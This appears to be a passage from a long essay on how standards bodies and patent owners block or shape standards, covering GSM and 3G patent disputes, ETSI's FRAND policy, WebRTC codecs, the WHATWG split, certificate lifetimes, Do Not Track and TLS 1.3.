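In 2016 3GPP had to choose the error-correcting codes for 5G, which add extra bits to a transmission so that the receiver can repair errors. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the companies that backed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the 1960s. Huawei led support for the much newer polar codes, and some companies wanted to keep the turbo codes used in 4G. In October, at a meeting in Lisbon, the radio group chose LDPC for long blocks of data and left short blocks and control messages undecided.

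The group settled the rest in Reno, Nevada, in November. Neither main camp had the 71 per cent needed to impose its code on everything, and each had enough support to block the other. The group chose LDPC for all the mobile broadband data and polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit.

The split between LDPC and polar codes had a technical justification, since LDPC decoders handle long blocks quickly and polar codes perform well on short ones. But every 5G phone now needs decoders for both, and companies on both sides could seek royalties on essential patents. If the camps had merely agreed to drop their objections to each other's code, Resnick would call the outcome horse-trading. Technical merit and bargaining both favored the split, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

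The split was possible only because 5G has separate channels. The IEEE committee that deadlocked over ultra-wideband radio was choosing a single design, with no second channel to offer the losing side, and neither faction could win the 75 per cent needed to confirm its proposal.

### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold lets a committee finish and limits what a company can gain by waiting, which matters most when that company profits from having no standard at all. CEN and CENELEC, for example, have shortened their approval procedure for some of the standards under the EU's AI Act. But the outvoted party may never implement the result. Suppose all four phone makers are large enough for ETSI's top weight. B, C and D can outvote A by 87 to 29, which is 75 per cent and enough to approve the common charger. But they sell only 55 per cent of the phones, and the charger needs 80 per cent. Weighting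 votes by company size does not prevent this, because ETSI's weights stop rising at €8 billion.

Resnick objects that voting changes how people argue. Once participants expect a majority to decide, they take sides early and defend their positions instead of looking for a design that most of them could accept. A committee that votes on one standard to save three months may lose that time on the next one.

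A high threshold protects a minority whether it has a sound objection or only a commercial motive. Companies that cannot tolerate the resulting delay may leave. Simcoe suggests that this helps explain the popularity of consortia such as the one behind Bluetooth, in which a few large firms organise the work. The outcome then depends on who is invited. A neutral party with the power to decide, as in the war-of-attrition model, would also shorten the delay.

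The number of votes on each side also depends on who takes part. Spulber models an industry in which inventors, suppliers, producers and distributors vote on a standard and then compete in the market. In the model, the number of firms of each type affects both their voting power and their market power. A type with many firms can dominate a ballot, but the only supplier of a component can still refuse to sell, even though it has just one vote.

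One response is to give the companies that must adopt a standard a separate vote. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the certificates that identify websites, requires approval from both certificate issuers and browser makers, so it is less likely to approve a rule that browser makers then ignore. A separate vote would not help the laboratory with the overheating tests, which makes no phones and would have no seat in either group. The IETF's rule would help it more, because the committee would have to address the test results before publishing the standard.

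## Mobile telephony and the owners of essential patents

The owner of an essential patent can block a standard without casting a vote. Even if ETSI's members had approved GSM, Europe's first digital mobile system, over Motorola's objections, anyone who built a GSM phone would still have needed a licence from Motorola. European network operators learned this in 1988, when they asked their suppliers for free licences. Ten years later, Qualcomm and Ericsson each withheld patents from the other's preferred design for third-generation (3G) phones, which put most of the proposals before the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in doubt.

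### Free licences for GSM

Work on GSM began in 1982 within CEPT, an association of European postal and telephone administrations. In 1987 the network operators of 15 countries signed a memorandum of understanding, promising to launch the system together. According to Iversen's *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* (2001), the operators' purchasing contracts required suppliers to license their essential patents free of charge within the CEPT area and on FRAND terms to anyone outside it.

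The operators could ask for this because together they were the only buyers of the equipment. Until then, each country's operator had also been the national regulator and had usually bought from one favoured domestic manufacturer, which dealt with any patent problems itself. These manufacturers thought the new terms unfair but did not challenge them at first, presumably because they could not risk offending their main customer.

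Motorola, an American company, had less to lose by refusing the operators' terms because it had little of the European market. It also counted on royalties to help pay for its research. It claimed between 24 and 30 essential patents, about three times as many as its nearest rival. In 1988 it refused the terms and demanded separate contracts.

The design of GSM made this refusal hard to get around. The specifications ran to about 10,000 pages and were unusually detailed so that equipment from different makers would work together. This detail increased the number of patents that a manufacturer could not avoid. European rules also made the standard compulsory for anyone selling into the market. By 1988 the main technical choices had been made, so designing around Motorola's patents would probably have delayed the joint launch.

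Some people in the industry accused Motorola of holding GSM to ransom. Motorola, with quiet support from some other suppliers, replied that the operators were using CEPT as a cartel to dictate licence terms. Both accusations had some merit. Motorola was bargaining with people who had already committed to a launch, and the operators had jointly set the price of other companies' inventions at zero. According to Iversen, the industry agreed only that the memorandum had failed.

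Motorola then licensed its patents company by company. *Motorola and Nokia Sign GSM Licensing and Certification Agreement* is the April 1993 announcement of a cross-licence, which lets each company use the other's patents. Such an exchange costs little for a company that has essential patents of its own. A newcomer without any must pay in cash instead, if the owners will deal with it at all.

Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits (2002), in *Intellectual property rights and standardization*, compiled a database of the essential GSM patents from patent statistics and the manufacturers' declarations to ETSI. They note that the designers had paid a lot of attention to patents, mainly to prevent any single owner from blocking the system, but that the finished standard still contained many essential ones. Bekkers and West (2006), in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*,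 count 140 essential GSM patents held by 23 owners (AT&T had six) six years after the first stable version of the standard. They put the total royalty on GSM equipment at between zero and 13 per cent. The range probably reflects what each manufacturer could offer in exchange.

Bekkers and West conclude that the patents brought revenue to a small group of participants and were a high barrier to later companies. Iversen is less worried, since royalties in the EU were not prohibitive and GSM spread to many countries. These findings are compatible because a system can be cheap enough for millions of customers even if only a few companies can afford to make it.

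### Licensing by default

ETSI had no patent policy when it took over GSM in 1989, a year after it was founded. It set out to write one that would prevent another refusal like Motorola's. ETSI's *Intellectual Property Policy and Procedures* (1991) is a draft that became public as an exhibit in Apple's lawsuit against Samsung. It would require every member to sign an undertaking to license any essential patent on request, for money and on FRAND terms. Members would also promise to state their maximum royalty when ETSI asked, and not to seek injunctions, which are court orders to stop a company from selling an infringing product.

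A member could withhold a patent only in exceptional cases, and only by telling ETSI within 90 days of the approval of the standard's first work programme. A member that said nothing by then was treated as having consented. If this rule had applied to the common charger, the inventor of the patented contacts would have had to give notice within 90 days of the decision to design a charger, perhaps a year before any engineer proposed using those contacts.

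ETSI's director acknowledged in a covering note that members disagreed about parts of the draft and were unlikely to agree soon. These parts concerned total royalties, patent searches and how buyers and sellers should share the risk of infringement. He suggested an interim policy that left them out.

ETSI's General Assembly approved a policy in March 1993. *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy* (Schindler, 2024) describes it from the recollections of Ruud Peters, who sat on ETSI's patent committee from 1989 to 1994 and later ran intellectual property at Philips. Sisvel, a patent licensing company, published the article on its website, so it gives the patent owners' side. By Peters's account, members had 180 days to withhold a patent, but that period began when a work programme was published, and the programme might describe the future standard in half a page. The policy also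 capped cumulative royalties and imposed binding arbitration. Peters blames the network operators, who in his view simply wanted to pay less.

Motorola, Philips, AT&T and Apple all objected. In June 1993 an American association of computer and business equipment makers, most of whose members also belonged to ETSI, complained to the European Commission that the undertaking amounted to compulsory licensing and broke competition law. The operators' side had won the vote, but the policy depended on signatures from the companies it had outvoted. ETSI first decided not to apply the policy and then abandoned it.

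A special committee met at Sauntehus in Denmark in June 1994 to look for a compromise. ETSI's *Final Texts from 3rd Plenary meeting* (1994), another exhibit from the Apple case, includes the minutes. One delegate read out the ISO definition of consensus. The Italian companies STET and Italtel stated for the record that they believed ETSI's members did not need licences for one another's essential patents. Most of the committee wanted to delete the royalty cap, but a minority insisted on keeping it.

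Licensing by default remained after this meeting, in a milder form. All the committee's members agreed that the period for withholding patents should begin only when a technical committee had approved a complete draft and ETSI had distributed it. Owners would then have 180 days to withhold a patent, or 90 if they had helped to write the draft. A member whose own proposal became part of the standard could not withhold the patents in it.

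In November 1994 the General Assembly dropped the undertaking and adopted an interim policy. Under clause 6.1, when ETSI learns of an essential patent, its director asks the owner to promise in writing, within three months, to grant irrevocable licences on fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The owner may require licensees to offer the same in return. It may also refuse, in which case ETSI must look for another technology. The FRAND wording came from a European Commission communication of October 1992, in which the Commission declined to define it more closely because fairness depends on the circumstances of each negotiation. The American association withdrew its complaint.

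### Rival histories of FRAND

Lawyers still argue about these events because courts must decide what a FRAND promise allows. Peters says that ETSI's members deliberately rejected the restrictions of 1993. The Nice decision supports him, but the Sauntehus text shows that the rejection was less clear-cut than he suggests. Five months before Nice, a committee had agreed to a version of licensing by default. A Mr Peters, presumably the same man, sat on that committee and reported for one of the working groups.

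Haas and Mossoff (2023) argue that a FRAND promise does not prevent an owner from seeking an injunction, partly because clause 6.1 replaced a proposed policy that prohibited injunctions. The 1991 draft does contain such a ban. But the Assembly abandoned the undertaking as a whole, so its members may not have objected to the ban in particular.

Pocknell, a British lawyer who advises on FRAND licensing, stresses that competition agencies warned ETSI more than thirty years ago about members who collectively choose some patented technologies and exclude others. Peters denies that competition law was the main concern and points to the policy's stated objectives, which are to keep essential patents available and to reward their owners fairly. The history gives some support to both views. The members mostly argued about availability and money, but a competition complaint helped bring down the 1993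 policy, though it came from companies that thought ETSI was asking too much of patent owners.

The operators lost their free licences and any ceiling on the price under the 1994 policy, and patent owners who gave the promise could no longer refuse a willing licensee. Nobody had agreed on what a licence should cost. Schindler repeats a common estimate that about three-quarters of lawsuits over essential patents involve patents declared to ETSI. Some of that share must reflect the number of phones sold worldwide.

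### Two refusals over 3G

The ITU had been planning a worldwide mobile system since 1985, and eventually named it IMT-2000. By the end of June 1998 it had ten proposals for the land-based radio link between phone and network. Most used code-division multiple access (CDMA), in which many phones transmit on the same frequencies at once and the receiver tells them apart by their codes. Qualcomm had turned CDMA from a military technology into a commercial system, cdmaOne. It now supported a successor, cdma2000, to which cdmaOne networks could upgrade gradually. In January 1998 ETSI had chosen a different version, W-CDMA, which Ericsson and Nokia backed and which suited GSM networks. The two designs differed in chip rate, the speed at which the code runs, and in how base stations kept time with one another.

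Hjelm's *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication* traces the dispute to late April 1998, when Qualcomm told ETSI that it would withhold its patents unless the European design became compatible with cdmaOne. In October Qualcomm announced that it had written to the ITU, offering to license its patents for cdma2000 on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms but refusing to promise the same for the W-CDMA proposals from Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States.

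Qualcomm said that it would license a standard that met three "fairness principles". The world should have a single CDMA standard. That standard should work equally well with the two main types of core network (the part of the system that routes calls), one used by GSM and the other by American systems. Where two technical options performed about equally, the standard should use the one more compatible with existing technology. The last principle would probably have settled most such choices in Qualcomm's favour, because cdmaOne was the CDMA system already in service.

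Principle and commerce are difficult to separate in this refusal. Operators that had built cdmaOne networks faced a real cost if the new standard ignored them. Hjelm also reports that Qualcomm expected a harmonised standard to increase its licensing revenue greatly. CDMA royalties were then only 4.1 per cent of its sales, or a little over $120 million a year. Asking what would have ended the refusal does not reveal which motive mattered more, because a compatible standard would have satisfied both.

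Ericsson had written to the ITU two weeks before Qualcomm. It claimed essential patents on both W-CDMA and cdma2000 and offered licences for both on FRAND terms, provided that other owners treated all the competing 3G standards alike. Otherwise it would withhold its own patents. *A new fight*, part of Ericsson's official history, describes the letter as a reply to a campaign that Qualcomm had begun in the spring. Hjelm's chronology supports that account, even though Ericsson's letter reached the ITU first.

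The two companies had been suing each other since the mid-1990s. One of the disputed patents was Ericsson's patent on soft handoff, in which a phone connects to a new base station before disconnecting from the old one. Ericsson maintained that W-CDMA did not infringe Qualcomm's patents and said it would go ahead without a licence. If Ericsson was right, Qualcomm did not own essential patents and its refusal could not have blocked the standard. The companies eventually settled, so no court decided the question.

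### A deadline without force

The ITU's patent policy gave a single owner unusual power to block a standard. An owner could waive its rights, promise to negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse both. If it refused, the ITU could not adopt the standard. Owners could not attach further conditions to their promises. ETSI would have accepted a promise that depended on reciprocity, but at the ITU Ericsson's conditional offer had the same effect as Qualcomm's refusal.

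The ITU wanted patent statements by 31 December 1998. On 7 December the ITU (1998) warned that, without a settlement, it might be able to consider only proposals that used time-division multiple access (TDMA), in which phones take turns on a frequency, as in GSM. This was a plausible fallback because TDMA accounted for about 80 per cent of the digital mobile market. But most companies had already decided to move to CDMA, and excluding it would have hurt them as much as it hurt the two companies that were blocking it.

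Qualcomm and Ericsson repeated their positions after the deadline, and the ITU did not carry out its threat. On 5 February the ITU (1999) said its members had agreed to the deadline voluntarily, and left them to decide whether a "pragmatic approach" would serve the industry better. Farrell and Simcoe's model suggests that a neutral party with a deadline can shorten a war of attrition, but this works only if the contestants believe that the party will act.

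The operators put more pressure on the two companies. After a meeting in Beijing in January 1999, fourteen of them, including NTT DoCoMo, China Telecom and Sprint PCS, sent the ITU an open letter that supported FRAND licensing and urged manufacturers to sign cross-licences as soon as possible. Manufacturers could not ignore the operators as easily as they could ignore the ITU, because the operators were the customers for 3G equipment. Industry associations urged all parties to consider a compromise, and many industry members asked for the technical work to go ahead separately from the patent dispute. Separating the two kept the refusals from stopping the engineers, but it also meant that companies went on investing in designs they might not be allowed to use.

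In December 1998 four senior American officials, including Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, wrote to the European commissioner Martin Bangemann to accuse the EU of keeping American technology out of its 3G market. Bangemann rejected the charge. According to Ericsson's history, he asked Ericsson and Nokia for material before replying that the EU required only one operator in each country to use the European system.

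### The bargain of March 1999

On 25 March 1999 Qualcomm and Ericsson announced that they had settled all their disputes over CDMA. They granted each other licences for cdmaOne, W-CDMA and cdma2000, with royalties on the CDMA phones either company sold. Qualcomm could also pass on rights under some Ericsson patents to its chip customers. Ericsson agreed to buy Qualcomm's network equipment business. Both companies promised the ITU and other standards bodies that they would license their essential patents on FRAND terms.

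The licences and promises were to take effect only when Ericsson completed the purchase, so for a time the whole industry's access to the patents depended on a sale between two of its members.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Wireless Firms Settle Lengthy Technology Dispute*, analysts expected Ericsson to pay between $500 million and $800 million for a Qualcomm business that had lost money since it began. Part of that price may have been for settling the dispute. Standards bodies discourage companies from paying each other to agree, but Qualcomm and Ericsson were negotiating outside any committee. Ericsson also had ordinary reasons to buy, as it was the only major phone maker without a CDMA phone and wanted a foothold in the American market. Investors seem to have thought both companies did well, since Qualcomm's shares rose 13 per cent that day and Ericsson's 11 per cent.

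After the sale, Qualcomm also had less to gain from one standard winning over the other. Without a network business, it could concentrate on phones and chips, and the cross-licence covered W-CDMA as well as cdma2000. In the war-of-attrition model, its vested interest, meaning the gap between winning and losing, had fallen.

### One name for several standards

The companies also agreed to support a single CDMA standard with three optional modes. One was essentially W-CDMA, another was cdma2000, and the third was a time-division version for frequency bands in which phones and base stations take turns transmitting. Each mode would work with both types of core network, as Qualcomm had wanted, and operators could choose any of the three.

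Industry leaders and officials from both sides of the Atlantic had accepted this arrangement before the deal, at a meeting of the Transatlantic Business Dialogue in February. The ITU adopted a similar framework in Fortaleza, Brazil, in March, with TDMA among the options, and approved detailed specifications in November. Ericsson's *A stroke of genius* credits Fred Hillebrand with the idea of calling the different technologies the "IMT-2000 family". The name allowed the ITU to announce a world standard without choosing between the designs, so nobody had to lose face.

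Qualcomm gave up its demand for a single converged design, but it could collect royalties on W-CDMA phones and its customers got an upgrade path. Ericsson kept W-CDMA and accepted that it would pay for Qualcomm's patents. According to RCR Wireless News' *QUALCOMM, ERICSSON LEAVE OTHERS TO DECIDE CHIP RATE*, the companies had not settled the chip rate or the method of synchronisation, and left further harmonisation to the operators. Several countries, particularly in Asia and Australia, had urged the ITU to agree on a single standard, but the ITU said the flexible approach was the only one with consensus.

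A group of operators did try to bring the designs closer together. In Ericsson's history, the company veteran Beijer dismisses the group as a farce invented by Qualcomm's American allies, and says that European operators took part "in order to disrupt things". Ericsson was Qualcomm's rival, so his view of those allies calls for caution. His claim about the European operators is more believable, since Ericsson had no obvious reason to make its own customers look bad.

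The 3G family of standards left phone makers to bridge two designs, W-CDMA and cdma2000. 3GPP wrote the specifications for W-CDMA, and a separate partnership, 3GPP2, wrote those for cdma2000. A phone built for one could not use the other's radio network unless its maker supported both. In the United States, operators already used four incompatible technologies, and customers often had to buy a new phone to change networks. The family did not by itself solve that problem. 3GPP's later compromise over the 5G codes, by contrast, put both codes into every phone.

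GSM remained a single system after its patent dispute. Motorola had asked for separate contracts and better terms, which suppliers could give it without changing the design. Qualcomm had a rival system and wanted the design changed, so money alone was less likely to satisfy it. Standard setters met its demand by adding an option to the 3G family instead of altering W-CDMA.

### Royalties and newcomers

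Bekkers and West counted the patents for GSM and for UMTS, the European 3G system built on W-CDMA, about six years after the first stable version of each, and found many more for UMTS.

| | GSM | UMTS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies claiming essential patents | 23 | 73 |
| Distinct patents | 140 | 1,227 |
| Estimated total royalty | 0 to 13 per cent | 20 per cent |

Nokia declared 248 of the UMTS patents, Ericsson 244, Qualcomm 228 and InterDigital 168. Together they declared 72 per cent of the total. Samsung came next with 86, followed by Motorola with 54, Philips with 45 and Siemens with 38.

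These numbers come from the owners' declarations. ETSI's (1998) list covers patents that owners had notified as "Essential, or potentially Essential", and a company can gain bargaining power by declaring too many. Bekkers and West cite an estimate that only 21 per cent of declared 3G patents were essential. The counts also leave out patents that companies did not declare, and six companies claimed to own essential patents without listing them. These errors cannot explain the whole increase, since even a fifth of 1,227 is well above the total that companies had declared for GSM.

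Part of the increase was a response to Motorola. Iversen reports that the other companies adopted Motorola's patent strategy, in a European industry that had previously paid little attention to patents. A holdout that wins better terms also shows its competitors how to get them. By the time of UMTS, Europe's telephone companies were dealing with dozens of patent owners.

A newcomer that wanted to make UMTS phones might have to negotiate with all 73 owners. If every owner also needed a licence from every other, the industry would need more than 5,000 licences. Manufacturers with patents could still exchange them, as Motorola and Nokia had done, but some of the new owners made no products and had no use for a manufacturer's patents. A patent pool, in which owners offer their patents together under one licence, would have saved much of this work. But only seven of the 73 owners joined the UMTS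 pool, including just one of the ten largest. A large owner with products of its own can usually do better by negotiating separately.

FRAND promises had removed the threat of outright refusal, but disputes over price and access continued. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, later reported that Ericsson, Nokia, Broadcom, NEC, Panasonic and Texas Instruments had accused Qualcomm of breaking its promise on 3G. They said it charged excessive royalties, refused fair licences to rival chip makers, and gave better rates to phone makers that bought only its chips. All six were Qualcomm's customers or competitors and stood to gain from lower royalties. Ericsson had also negotiated the 1999 settlement.

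## Internet standards and the software makers who decide what ships

A FRAND promise allows manufacturers to implement a standard but does not require anyone to do so. On the internet, the companies that write browsers, run servers and sell network equipment decide whether to implement a standard, and they decide again with each new version of their products. They can take years to adopt an approved standard, as they have with the standards for securing the routes between networks. They can also impose on everyone a rule that a standards body has rejected.

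### Two video codecs in every browser

WebRTC is a set of standards that lets browsers hold video calls without extra software. A call works only if both ends share a codec, the method that compresses and decompresses video, so an IETF working group wanted to require one in every browser. Alvestrand and Grange (2013), in *VP8 as RTCWEB Mandatory to Implement*, argued for VP8, which their employer Google owned and licensed free of charge. Companies including Ericsson, Microsoft, Cisco and Apple preferred H.264. Most phones and conferencing systems already used it, but it required a paid licence from a patent pool.

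Either camp could refuse to ship the other's codec. H.264's per-copy royalties were a particular problem for Mozilla, because anyone may copy and redistribute its Firefox browser. VP8 carried patent risk too. In March 2013 Nokia told the IETF that it held patents covering VP8 and would not promise to license them, although Google had just reached a settlement with other patent owners to protect VP8's users.

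That October, Cisco tried to remove price as an objection. It published the source code of its own H.264 software, offered compiled copies for anyone to download, and undertook to pay the royalties on those copies. The patent pool capped what one company owed in a year, so extra downloads would cost Cisco little once it had reached the cap. Mozilla agreed to have Firefox download the compiled file. The file had to come from Cisco's servers because the payment covered only copies that Cisco distributed itself. A programmer who changed the code and compiled a new version would need a licence.

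The offer covered Firefox's bill but did not address the wider objection that a web standard should not depend on one company's willingness to keep paying. The working group met a few days later and still could not agree. It took another year to settle on a compromise, set out in RFC 7742, *WebRTC Video Processing and Codec Requirements* (Roach, 2016). Browsers and other WebRTC applications that handle video must include both codecs. If one codec proved to be royalty-free, the working group planned to make the other optional, but only for applications other than browsers. Bortzmeyer (2016), in *RFC 7742*, calls the debate very long and very bitter, and the choice more political than technical.

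The outcome resembles the split between 5G codes, except that a video call has no second channel to give to the losing side, so every browser includes two codecs that do the same job. Large companies could afford that. The cost fell mainly on small developers of calling apps, because Cisco paid on their behalf only if they used its compiled file.

Even then, browser makers could ignore the requirement. Apple added WebRTC to Safari in 2017 with only H.264, although RFC 7742 required browsers to support both H.264 and VP8. It added VP8 in 2019. For two years, developers who wanted to reach iPhones had to use H.264.

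### Browser makers leave the W3C

In the early 2000s the W3C planned to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with a stricter family of formats based on XHTML. Old pages were full of errors that browsers tolerated, and the new formats would have dropped compatibility with those pages. Opera and Mozilla thought this was a mistake. At a workshop in San Jose in June 2004, they asked the W3C to extend HTML instead, so that authors could build applications that still worked in existing browsers.

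About 60 people attended the workshop, where a proposal to extend both HTML and the programming interface to web pages lost a straw poll by 8 votes to 11 (W3C 2004). A narrower version, without the programming interface, lost by 8 to 14. The polls were not binding, but the W3C decided to put no resources into the idea. W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, an archived wiki page, collects the losing side's responses. Hickson, then at Opera, reported that every browser maker present favoured some variant of the proposal, but that the other members easily outnumbered them. He was already wondering whether to do the work elsewhere and submit it to a standards body once browsers had implemented it.

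Within days he and others from Opera, Mozilla and Apple had set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and were writing what became HTML5. Their browsers had few users. Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer had roughly nine in ten, did not join. The W3C's plan needed Microsoft even more than theirs did, because Internet Explorer could not properly open a page in strict XHTML until 2011. A page with the WHATWG's additions still opened there, without the new features, so the smaller browser makers, unlike the W3C, could begin without Microsoft.

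The W3C gradually moved toward the WHATWG's position. According to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019), the W3C decided in 2006 to work with the WHATWG and closed its own XHTML 2 group in 2009. In 2012 the two bodies divided the editing, and from then on each published its own version of HTML as the standard. Browser makers followed the WHATWG's version.

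The last fight was over the Document Object Model (DOM), the interface through which programs change a web page. In 2018 the W3C tried to advance its own copy, version 4.1, and Lifehacker Australia reported that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla formally objected. The W3C had hundreds of other members, but according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*, the text went no further and browsers did not implement it.

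Under the agreement of May 2019, the WHATWG maintains HTML and the DOM, and the W3C has stopped publishing its own versions. The W3C takes snapshots of the WHATWG's text through its own approval process, and helps its members raise issues about accessibility, privacy and the needs of different languages. Disagreements go to the WHATWG's steering group, then to the W3C's technical advisers and Director. Either side may end the agreement if a rival version appears. The WHATWG had by then become more formal than when Hickson started it. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* announced in 2017 that the companies behind the four main browser engines (the part of a browser that turns code into a page) had adopted a patent policy and formed the steering group. The same four companies objected to DOM 4.1.

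Opera helped found WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, but had no seat on its steering group because it had replaced its own browser engine with Google's. Microsoft made the same switch in 2020 and kept its seat. An addition to the standard needs the support of at least two implementers, and only three engines now count toward that number, Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's. No single company can block a feature under that rule, but any two of the three can by declining to support it.

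### How certificates became shorter

When a browser makes a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate issuer signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser or operating system maker keeps a list of issuers whose signatures it accepts. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers vote separately, writes the common rules, including how long a certificate may last.

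A long certificate life is convenient for website owners but risky for their visitors. If a company sells its domain, it can impersonate the new owner until the old certificate expires. In 2019 an issuer could rely on a check of the applicant for 825 days, and on the last of those days issue a certificate valid for another 825, so an error could last four and a half years. Google proposed cutting both periods to 398 days. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven browser makers and other software suppliers voted yes, but only 11 issuers did, with 20 against. The proposal failed because the rules required two-thirds of the issuers. It would also have failed on a combined count, with 18 votes out of 38.

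Website owners had no vote, and the issuers spoke for them. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why the issuer Entrust voted against the ballot. He wrote that it addressed hypothetical problems without a full security analysis and that customers disliked it. Of the customers who answered a poll by the issuer DigiCert, 81 per cent were opposed, and 70 per cent replaced their certificates without any automation. People who dislike a change are more likely to answer such a poll, but customers without automation would have had to replace their certificates by hand twice as often.

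Apple went ahead without the Forum. *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (CA/Browser Forum, 2020) records its representative saying that Apple devices would refuse certificates issued from 1 September that exceeded the limit. Google's representative expressed support at the same meeting. Cooper, a consultant, put the two companies' share of browsers in use at over 80 per cent, but Apple's share alone was enough to impose the limit. Hardly any public website could accept showing an error to everyone with an iPhone, and running a second certificate for other visitors would have been pointless work.

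Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) announced that Firefox's rules would include the new limit whether or not the Forum agreed. Every certificate issuer on Mozilla's list had told it that they intended to comply by September. The Forum then added the browsers' separate requirements, including the 398-day limit, to the common rules in a ballot that issuers approved 15 to 4.

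| Ballot | Longest lifetime | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browser makers and other software suppliers: yes, no, abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser requirements | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days, in stages to 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

Seven issuers that had voted no in 2019, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy, voted yes ten months later. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) explains that an issuer that wants every browser to accept its certificates already has to satisfy the "union of the most-restrictive policies". An issuer therefore gained nothing from a laxer common text, and a single text was easier to follow. The failed 2019 ballot would have taken effect in April 2020 and Apple's limit began in September, so the issuers' refusal delayed the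 limit by five months.

Apple proposed the next reduction inside the Forum. Under CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. By then an issuer will be able to rely on a check of the domain for only ten days. Supporters argue that browsers cannot depend on revocation, in which an issuer cancels a bad certificate early, because the lists of cancelled certificates are slow and often incomplete, whereas every browser can read an expiry date. Renewing certificates this often by hand is very laborious, so the schedule also pushes website owners towards software that does it for them.

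No issuer voted against the ballot. In *Root Causes 486* (2025), Tim Callan of the issuer Sectigo gave two reasons, that many issuers feared a repeat of 2020 and that Apple had conceded an extra year before the last stage. He also praised the Forum for reaching agreement without outside force. No government forced the issuers, but they knew what had happened the last time they refused, so the 25 to 0 vote does not show how many of them wanted 47 days. Sectigo endorsed the ballot and sells software for automatic renewal, so it had more to gain than most. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained. In a statement that AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes, it called the final step "too drastic" and feared that some sites would give up encryption rather than automate.

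### Do Not Track

Browser makers had no such power over advertisers. Do Not Track let a browser send a one-line message with each page request to ask the site and its advertising partners not to track the user across the web. Mozilla added it to Firefox in 2011, other browser makers did the same, and the W3C formed a working group to define what companies receiving the message had to do.

The advertising companies were the holdouts. They controlled the servers that received the Do Not Track request, and browsers could not detect whether they obeyed it. Tracking made their advertisements more valuable, so a company that complied would lose revenue to those that did not. For a while they seemed willing to cooperate, because American regulators had called for such a tool and legislation looked possible. In February 2012 the industry's main self-regulatory group promised at the White House to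 honour the signal by the end of the year.

Microsoft then announced that its next browser would send the message by default. The advertisers replied that a message sent by default no longer expressed a user's choice and that they would not honour it. Their objection was reasonable, because the draft standard assumed that users would choose to send the message. But the change showed how much the advertisers' promise had depended on few people using the setting. An advertising company loses little by honouring the message from one user in twenty, but it would lose much of its business if half of users sent it.

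The W3C working group on Do Not Track argued for years over what counted as tracking. The advertisers' group walked out in 2013, and the W3C closed the working group in January 2019 without publishing a final standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards, partly because trackers could use it to help identify a browser. A 2013 California law required websites only to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by stating that it did not respond.

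Two workarounds did better. First, Apple and Mozilla began to block tracking instead of asking advertisers to stop. In 2017 Safari began restricting tracking cookies, the small files that let an advertiser recognise a visitor on different sites, and in 2019 Firefox began doing so by default. Neither browser needed advertisers' consent, though trackers have looked for other ways to recognise people. Second, California gave legal force to Global Privacy Control, a newer signal much like Do Not Track. The state's privacy rules oblige many businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring such signals, among other things.

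### Banks, TLS 1.3 and a second standards body

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In older versions, a browser could use the server's long-term public key to encrypt the secret for a connection. Anyone with a copy of the matching private key could then decrypt the traffic, including recordings made months before. Banks and other large companies relied on this to trace faults, detect fraud and keep records, and they put copies of their own private keys on monitoring equipment inside their data centres.

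TLS 1.3 removed that method. For each connection, the browser and server each create a temporary pair of keys, exchange the public halves, calculate a shared secret and delete the private halves. Someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's long-term key still can't decrypt it. This protects users from spies and criminals, but it also prevents the bank's monitoring equipment from reading the traffic.

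In September 2016 a group representing large American financial firms asked the IETF working group to keep the old method. The engineers had dropped it two years earlier and were not persuaded. Supporters of monitoring then proposed two designs, the second of which would have let a server share its keys only if the browser agreed. At a meeting in London in March 2018 the chairs found no consensus to take it up, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 without it that August.

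The companies had overestimated their power to block TLS 1.3. They ran many servers and could delay its use there by staying on the older version, which browsers continued to support. But the new protocol could work elsewhere without them, and large websites and browser makers were ready to ship it. The companies also could not show that there was no substitute for passive copies of traffic. A company can record activity on its own servers, or place a device in the path that decrypts and re-encrypts each connection, although both cost more.

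So they went to another body, ETSI, which in November 2018 published a variant first called Enterprise TLS. In this variant, the server keeps the same "temporary" key pair for a long time and gives a copy to the monitoring equipment. To a browser, the connection looks like an ordinary TLS 1.3 exchange, and a single connection doesn't reveal whether the key has been reused. The variant therefore needed no support from browser makers. ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected to the name. Critics, including the EFF, objected that visitors to a site could lose the new protection without knowing. Companies would use the variant mostly inside their own data centres, so outsiders cannot easily tell how widely it is used.

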